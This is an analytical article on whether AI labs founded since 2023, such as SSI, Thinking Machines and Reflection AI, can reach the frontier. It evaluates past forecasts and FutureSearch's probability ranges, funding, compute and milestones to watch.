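Under the rules as written, R1 probably should count. Stanford's yearly AI survey found that it briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to AI News, and a tie for first place is enough. The decision has a large effect on how good the forecasts look. A common measure is the Brier score:

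Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If R1 counts, the January price scores 0.16 and the April price 0.01. If it doesn't, and no other outsider qualifies before 2028, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81, respectively. Only 48 people had traded by April, so the prices are weak evidence either way.

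Traders also argued about whether a company could qualify by adjusting a model that an established lab had released. One trader, Eli Tyre, objected that most of a model's ability comes from its expensive initial training, so dozens of companies could tie for first using a model that another company had paid to train. Kendiukhov agreed to exclude such models. Sernau had also overlooked the difference between adjusting a released model and training a new one.

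DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, have passed the easier top-five test. No lab founded since the Manifold question opened has done so.

### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report, a yearly review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has published predictions since 2018 and graded them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* lists 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses among the 69 graded so far. Five of the 69 are closely relevant to new or catching-up labs.

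| Year | Prediction for the next 12 months | Official grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic will establish itself as a third pole of research on general AI | Miss | Claude ranked second on Arena in spring 2023 |
| 2021 | A well-funded new company will pursue general AI through one line of business | Hit | The company was Adept, which gave up in 2024 |
| 2023 | Someone will spend over $1 billion training one model | Miss | Nobody was known to have done so by late 2024 |
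| 2024 | An open model will surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests | Hit | R1 did, narrowly |
| 2025 | A Chinese lab will take the lead on a major leaderboard | Hit | Moonshot's Kimi K3 led Arena's web-development ranking |

The last grade is too generous because it rests on web development, which is a narrow task. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said the result should cover broad capability and that a win on a narrow task would not be enough. Of the five predictions, the last one was the most relevant to whether outsiders can reach the top, though counting it as a miss would lower the overall hit rate only from 48% to 46%.

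The R1 grade is fair, though the margins were under one percentage point on all three tests that the State of AI Report cites. The Adept grade is also fair, but the prediction was only that a lab would be founded, and predicting its success would have been much harder.

A hit rate also depends on how difficult the predictions are. One correct prediction, that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, was a safe one. Benaich's team doesn't give probabilities, so we can't tell whether it was more confident about the predictions that came true.

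### What forecasters had to gain

Established labs benefit when entry looks hopeless, because investors and researchers are then less likely to fund or join a rival. Altman's answer in Delhi served that interest. Anthropic, by contrast, was itself a new lab raising money in 2023, and the idea that the leaders of 2025 would be impossible to catch gave investors a reason to commit immediately. Lee similarly told NetEase that American labs can justify their valuations only by persuading investors that the first company to build general AI will take the whole market.

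Investors can gain from naming finalists, which makes shares in those labs look safer, or from predicting a new wave of challengers, which makes early investments in challengers look sensible. Sequoia held stakes in OpenAI and xAI, two of its five finalists, and in SSI, which it added to the competitors in 2025. Benaich also invests in AI companies, and *The Year AI Went Industrial* notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. FutureSearch sells forecasts, so it has a reason to publicise the ones that come true.

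Lee's view changed as his company's business changed. In late 2023, when 01.AI was training large models, he said China's AI startups were in a "qualifying round" (Osawa and Yang). By March 2025, when he named DeepSeek as the front-runner, 01.AI was selling software based on DeepSeek's models.

None of this proves a forecast wrong, and Sequoia's list did well. Sernau's motives were less obvious, since he wrote his memo for colleagues and criticised his own employer in it, but the memo contained more errors than Sequoia's list.

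### Timing and Chinese labs

Forecasters often predicted the right direction but the wrong date. The State of AI Report's prediction about Anthropic was roughly a year early. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin extrapolated the narrowing gap between open and closed models to zero. On that date, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model was still about three months behind. The prediction was wrong, though the gap was small compared with earlier years. Dborin had assumed that the gap would keep closing at the same rate, but the closed labs could also speed up.

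Chinese labs were the largest omission from these predictions. Sequoia and FutureSearch included none among their five, and Gil mentioned DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot's Kimi but left them for another post. These forecasters mainly followed American companies.

After R1, forecasters who considered China focused on DeepSeek. In April 2026, traders gave it a 21% chance of having the top-ranked model on Arena at some point that year (Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*). That market closes at the end of December, and by September DeepSeek was outside the top seven on the Intelligence Index. The highest-ranked Chinese companies were Moonshot and Z.AI, and neither was among Lee's three survivors.

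Lee was better at judging Chinese labs as a group. He told NetEase that they had trailed American labs by about three to 12 months, and by around six months on average, which is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

TechNode (2025) listed six leading Chinese AI startups when it covered Lee's forecast: 01.AI, Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. Because the list dates from March 2025, it includes companies that later faded. Eighteen months later, only one of the six, Moonshot, was in the top five. That 17% success rate is close to the rate for the startups at Seoul. A forecaster could reasonably have expected one of the six to break through, but Lee did not pick Moonshot, even though he ran one of the six companies and knew the market well.

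## Labs founded since 2024 and the forecasts for them

Sequoia, Gil and Lee named likely winners without saying how sure they were. FutureSearch has published ranges of dates for when each of six neolabs might first have a frontier model: Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop. It describes them as the labs that aim at general AI and have several billion dollars to spend, although Ineffable and AMI have each raised only about $1 billion.

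### The six labs in December 2026

SSI has the most money but has shown the public nothing. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and a reported $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. These add up to $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. The Nvidia deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In July the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August. None had appeared by 25 November, and FutureSearch cut its estimated probability that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 3%.

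Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 and entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place. A later model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 30.6 in November. That was the best result for any model with downloadable weights from outside China, but it was almost 25 points below tenth place, as FutureSearch notes. The smaller Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 when it came out on 20 November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

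Larger models have not helped Thinking Machines so far. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters at a time and scored 25 in October, while Inkling-Small uses 12 billion and scored 26. This is worrying because the lab plans to use far more compute. In March 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with the first due in early 2027, according to Forkast. At Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, one gigawatt would cost about 25 times the lab's seed round, so other companies would have to finance most of it. The lab was reportedly close to raising another $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, but by 25 November nobody had reported that the round had closed, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*.

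Reflection AI's founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from DeepMind and want to build the leading American model with downloadable weights. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* covers the company's $2 billion round of October 2025. FutureSearch puts the company's total funding at about $4.6 billion but counts only $2.13 billion as firmly confirmed. The rest is a round of about $2.5 billion in spring 2026 that is listed in the company's data profiles but received little press coverage.

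Reflection rents chips from SpaceX for about $150 million a month under a contract that runs through 2029, although either side can end it with 90 days' notice. That contract alone would use up $2.13 billion in 14 months, or $4.6 billion in about two and a half years. Reflection also has a deal worth over $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius, according to FutureSearch. Its first large model, Beam 1.0, came out on 16 October. In late November, Beam scored 18, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 46 or 47 (FutureSearch). The Financial Times reported in October that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it.

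Ineffable Intelligence raised its $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. A British government fund contributed $20 million, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* The lab's training cluster started up in June, but the lab had published no paper, test result or demonstration by 26 November (FutureSearch).

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company has published theoretical papers but no model. Alexandre LeBrun runs it. LeCun is executive chairman and in August also became a partner in an investment firm.

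Discovery Loop launched on 5 August. Its founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google. They plan to build AI systems that run thousands of experiments in parallel, starting with machine learning experiments, according to Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*. Radical co-led the seed round. The company did not disclose the amount raised, which Axios reported only as "hundreds of millions" of dollars. By mid-November Discovery Loop had hired roughly 11 to 14 people besides the founders and had announced no research results or products (FutureSearch).

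Of the new labs, only Thinking Machines and Reflection have a score on the index. In November, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. Meta's best model scored 50.1, Moonshot's 46.5 and SpaceXAI's 35.5. Moonshot had overtaken SpaceXAI and was probably the fifth-ranked company. Thinking Machines was about 16 points short of passing the top-five test, and Reflection was about 28 points short.

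### FutureSearch's forecasts

The table gives FutureSearch's medians as of November, with ranges in brackets. The true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median.

| Lab | First frontier model | Compute, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | Total capital raised by end of 2028 | Senior staff from leading labs, August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 (Nov 2027 to July 2039) | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | $12.5bn ($8bn–$34bn) | 3 (2–7) |
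| Reflection AI | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | $7.6bn ($3bn–$18bn) | 14 (2–31) |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | $8.8bn ($2bn–$25bn) | 6 (3–12) |
| Ineffable | October 2036 (Aug 2029 to never) | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | $4.5bn ($1.1bn–$15bn) | 7 (4–14) |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | $6.5bn ($0.8bn–$30bn) | 12 (6–26) |
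| AMI Labs | June 2039 (Sept 2030 to never) | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | $2.6bn ($1bn–$9bn) | 2 (0–5) |

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch sees a 10% chance that the true figure is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. Where the range ends in "never", FutureSearch sees at least a 10% chance that the lab never has a frontier model.

The six median compute forecasts add up to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of 2028, less than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer chips will do more work per gigawatt, but the leading labs will have those too. In late November, FutureSearch lowered its median for Thinking Machines to 0.7 gigawatts and for Ineffable to 0.11, citing tighter finance for startups.

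Reflection's compute shows how FutureSearch gets from a contract to a power figure. If SpaceX charges the $3,800 per chip per month that FutureSearch estimates Anthropic pays, then $150 million a month rents about 39,500 chips. Each needs about 3.1 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads:

39,500 × 3.1 kW ≈ 0.12 gigawatts

That equals FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2028. FutureSearch therefore expects Reflection to have about as much compute in two years as it may be renting now, mainly because the company might run short of money or sell itself.

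The figures in the last column of the table include people already at each lab. FutureSearch counts people who held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including founders, so SSI starts with two and Discovery Loop with four. Thinking Machines already has between five and nine, so a median of six for August 2027 implies little or no growth.

### How FutureSearch makes and scores them

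FutureSearch uses AI agents to research each question on the web and produce a range of answers. A second step, described in FutureSearch's *World Modeling*, compares the answer with forecasts on related questions and adjusts them all to fit one view of their shared causes. For example, the forecast of a lab's compute should fit the forecast of how much money the lab will raise. For all six neolabs, this step moved the forecast date of a first frontier model later, by a few months for SSI and several years for Discovery Loop. FutureSearch explains these changes in words but doesn't publish a formula or the weight it gives to each factor.

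The second step produced a small improvement when FutureSearch tested it on past questions with nine AI forecasters. Epoch AI explains that forecasters in these tests search a frozen copy of the internet, so they can't look up the answers. All nine improved, by 0.0003 to 0.0031 on the Brier scale, and four of the gains were statistically significant on their own, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*. The company also led a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* uses Metaculus data to estimate that the best AI systems score about 31, against 36 for top professional forecasters. These results are good evidence of skill on questions that are resolved soon, but they can't show how well anyone forecasts the 2030s.

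The medians have also been unstable. In August, FutureSearch's median for SSI was early 2029, about two years earlier than the November figure. FutureSearch's articles on the individual labs give another set of medians.

| Lab | Median in the November comparison | Median quoted in the lab's own article |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | June 2030 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2034 |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | June 2030 |
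| Ineffable | October 2036 | March 2034 |

Reflection ranks second in the first column and last in the second, so the order of the labs is uncertain even within FutureSearch's work.

One forecast can already be checked. FutureSearch gave a median of 25 January 2027 for the release of Reflection's flagship model and a 10th percentile of 15 October 2026. Reflection released Beam on 16 October 2026. FutureSearch had given a release that early only about a 10% chance, which suggests that it was too pessimistic about timing, although one case proves little. Beam may also be weaker than the model FutureSearch had in mind. According to The Information, Reflection plans a larger version for early 2027.

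FutureSearch's test counts models rather than companies. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 alone held three of the top five places because Artificial Analysis separately lists versions of a model that reason for different lengths of time.

A lab that releases nothing has to qualify through the fallback rule in FutureSearch, which relies on credible reporting and independent expert assessment. The forecast for SSI is therefore about when outsiders establish that it has a frontier model, which could be years after SSI trains one if it keeps the model secret. SSI could also qualify too early, because one impressed expert and a few leaks could satisfy the rule before anyone has tested the model thoroughly.

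### What puts one lab ahead of another

Of the three resources in the table, expected capital matches the order of the dates most closely. Its rank correlation with an earlier frontier model is 0.89, compared with 0.49 for compute and 0.20 for senior staff. These correlations are not evidence of what causes success, because they cover only six labs and the same system made all the forecasts and adjusted them to agree with each other.

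The largest gap between forecasts comes from what the labs are trying to build, not from capital. FutureSearch expects Reflection and Discovery Loop to raise similar amounts, and expects Discovery Loop to have more compute and almost as many senior staff, yet its median date for Discovery Loop is more than six years later. Reflection wants to build a general-purpose language model with a high score. Discovery Loop plans to use other companies' models to run experiments, and FutureSearch notes that it may never train a flagship model itself. The forecasts for Ineffable and AMI are also late, mainly because those labs have chosen methods whose results a language-model index may not measure.

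The three later medians therefore reflect doubt about whether the lab's research will work and whether the result would count under FutureSearch's rule. A government worried about powerful AI should care mostly about whether the research will work, because Ineffable could build a very capable system long before that system counted under the rule.

### The chance that at least one succeeds

AMI's 10th percentile, September 2030, is the latest of the six. By then, each lab has at least a 10% chance of having had a frontier model. If the six chances were independent, the chance that at least one lab succeeds would be

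1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

But they are not independent. Nvidia has invested in five of the six, and all six need more money from the same investors and are trying to catch up with the same leaders. If the leaders start improving faster or AI funding becomes scarce, most of the six will suffer together.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of favourable conditions, in which the leaders slow down and money stays plentiful, and each neolab has a 45% chance. In the other 80% of cases each has a 1.25% chance. Every lab still has an overall chance of 10%:

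0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.10

The chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.55⁶) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9875⁶) = 0.25

With shared causes, the chance that at least one of the six labs succeeds falls from 47% to 25%, although each lab's own chance is still 10%. The expected number of successes also stays at 0.6, but successes are more likely to come in groups, and it is more likely that all six fail. If the six always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 10%. Competition for a few places has the opposite effect, because one lab's success makes another's less likely. FutureSearch publishes a range for each lab but no estimate for the group, so we can't tell how strongly it thinks the six are linked.

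Ten per cent is also only a minimum for most of the labs. Drawing straight lines between the published percentiles gives these rough chances by September 2030:

| SSI | Reflection AI | Thinking Machines | Ineffable | Discovery Loop | AMI Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 37% | 35% | 16% | 16% | 10% |

With these figures, the chance of at least one success is 85% if the labs' outcomes are independent. It is at least 43% even if they aren't, because that is SSI's chance alone. The forecasts are therefore more favourable to neolabs as a group than the late medians suggest.

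FutureSearch's forecasts are also more favourable than the base rates. A straight-line estimate from them gives SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines each a 20% to 30% chance by mid-2029, whereas the pace of entry since 2024 implied 5% to 8% for an average neolab. These three have much more money than the average neolab, so their chances should be higher. But the rough figure even for neolabs with billion-dollar rounds was only 1 in 8, and that was for an easier test than FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's dates for the three may well be too early.

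### Whether backing a neolab is a bet against rapid progress

FutureSearch concludes that investors in neolabs don't believe in recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed within a few years, a lab that started years behind with a fraction of the chips will probably never catch up. On this argument, anyone investing $1 billion in such a lab must expect progress to be slow enough for the lab to matter in the 2030s.

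The argument depends on timing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic benefits if investors think the leaders will soon be out of reach, though Clark calls his view reluctant. Linear interpolation between FutureSearch's percentiles gives SSI a 23% chance of having a frontier model by the end of 2028, and Reflection and Thinking Machines about 15% each. These estimates average over fast and slow progress, so they should be lower if Clark is right.

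FutureSearch's own forecast for superhuman AI is later, around 2031. It expects SSI and Reflection to reach the frontier at about the same time, and Thinking Machines in January 2032. It also predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious", but its own medians don't support that much confidence.

What investors believe is even harder to infer, because a small chance of a very large gain can justify an investment. Suppose someone buys shares in Ineffable at its $5.1 billion valuation and expects the company to be worth $500 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If later rounds halve the investor's share, the chance of success at which the investment breaks even is

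$5.1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 billion) = 2%

An investor could think it 95% likely that rapid progress will make Ineffable irrelevant and still expect to make money on average. This leaves out the return the money could earn elsewhere, which would somewhat raise the chance of success needed to break even.

Investors can also make money from a lab that never becomes a leading developer. The chipmaker AMD is buying World Labs, another neolab that builds models of the physical world, for $8.2 billion, according to FutureSearch. World Labs was previously valued at about $5 billion.

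Some backers say they are betting on superintelligence. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write for Sequoia that the lab's mission is "to make first contact with superintelligence". A lead investor in Discovery Loop described its goal as "recursively self-improving superintelligence", according to FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First*. Investors have good reason to promote their investments, but these statements suggest they don't expect AI to stall. They are more likely betting that the current leaders won't reach superintelligence first, or that a neolab will be worth a lot even if they do.

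### Different methods, open models and other businesses

Ineffable and AMI can reply that the leaders are using the wrong method. If language models stop improving before they reach human-level AI, the leaders' extra compute will be a smaller advantage than it seems. Ineffable plans to build a system that learns everything through trial and error, with no initial training on human text. Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. But those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most useful work. FutureSearch gives a 51% chance that Ineffable's first public result will come from games or simulated environments, and a 15% chance that it will come from mathematics.

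LeCun argues that language models "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Fortune, 2026). AMI trains world models, which learn from video and physical interaction to predict what will happen next. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a 21% chance that AMI will beat the leading language models on a recognised test before 2028. LeBrun has made the much weaker claim that world models complement language models, which would not require the leading language models to fail.

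Of the three replies, only this one gives a way for a small lab to overtake the leaders, but it has the least evidence so far. Even if a new method worked, the leaders could copy it and apply it with far more compute, unless the lab kept it secret for long enough.

Reflection replies that many customers want a model they can download, inspect and run themselves, and that some won't use a Chinese one. It expects to sell to large companies and governments. Reflection has signed agreements covering 17 American national laboratories and some Pentagon networks, but these have no published prices, according to FutureSearch. The same article's median forecast for Reflection's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is $35 million, about what Reflection now pays SpaceX in a week. It also gives Reflection only a 5% chance of having the best downloadable model at any time before 2028. American customers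 who want an open American model can already choose Inkling 2 Small, which scored about 12 points higher than Beam.

Thinking Machines offers the strongest case that a lab doesn't need to have the best model. It told customers that its model Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Fortune (2026) reports that the lab doesn't plan to make money from Inkling itself. It earns its revenue from Tinker, a tool that customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater use to adapt models to their own work. In late November, FutureSearch estimated this revenue at $150 million to $250 million a year, up from almost nothing a year earlier.

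If Tinker keeps growing, Thinking Machines could do well for its investors without becoming a major developer. Even FutureSearch's median forecast of $460 million a year by the end of 2027 would pay for only about 1% of a gigawatt of computing capacity. The lab would still need outside money to compete with the leaders, and if it has a profitable niche, it may find the risk hard to justify.

### Events to watch in 2027 and 2028

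A new funding round or a delivery of chips shouldn't raise the forecast of a lab's success much, because both are likely whether or not its research is going well. A high score on a broad, independent test should raise it more, because a lab that will fail is much less likely to get one. Bad news about funding can be more informative than good news, since a lab that can't pay for its next training run has little chance of catching up.

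| Date | Lab and event | Would raise its chances | Would lower its chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Thinking Machines: first Vera Rubin systems due | Systems running on time and the $5 billion round closed | A long delay or a much smaller order |
| Early 2027 | Reflection: larger model planned | A score close to the best Chinese open models | Another gap of nearly 30 points, or a sale to Nvidia |
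| August 2027 | Discovery Loop: first year of Google's compute ends | A larger contract for training its own models | A return to Google, or a decision to rely on Gemini |
| October 2027 | Discovery Loop: median date for a first research result produced by its system | A method that clearly improves large models | A result that turns out to be mostly the staff's work |
| November 2027 | Ineffable: median date for a first public result | Strong results in mathematics or another broad field | Nothing by the end of 2028 |
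| End of 2027 | SSI: 10th percentile for a frontier model has passed | An expert outside the company confirms a strong model | Continued silence, or senior departures |
| End of 2027 | Thinking Machines: deadline for a model in the top ten | A model in or near the top ten | A gap that has grown beyond 25 points |
| March 2028 | AMI: median date for a first public product | A clear win over language models on a recognised test | A product for a single industry only |
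| End of 2028 | All six: compute and capital totals | Totals well above the medians | Compute no higher than in 2026 |

Whether Thinking Machines has a top-ten model before 2028 is the closest to a direct test of catching up. FutureSearch's article gives this a 14% chance, but its separate page for the question gave 5% in November. The lab's first large model trained on the new hardware is unlikely before late 2027, so reaching the top ten a few months late would be less discouraging than finishing that model and still falling short.

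SSI's silence should count against it only slowly, because FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that the lab will publish nothing through 2028. The forecast for when SSI will have a frontier model gives a 10% chance by November 2027 and has a median of April 2031. If November 2027 passes without one, the new median will be the current 55th percentile, which linear interpolation puts at about April 2032. The median would therefore move back by about a year even if nothing had gone wrong at the lab.
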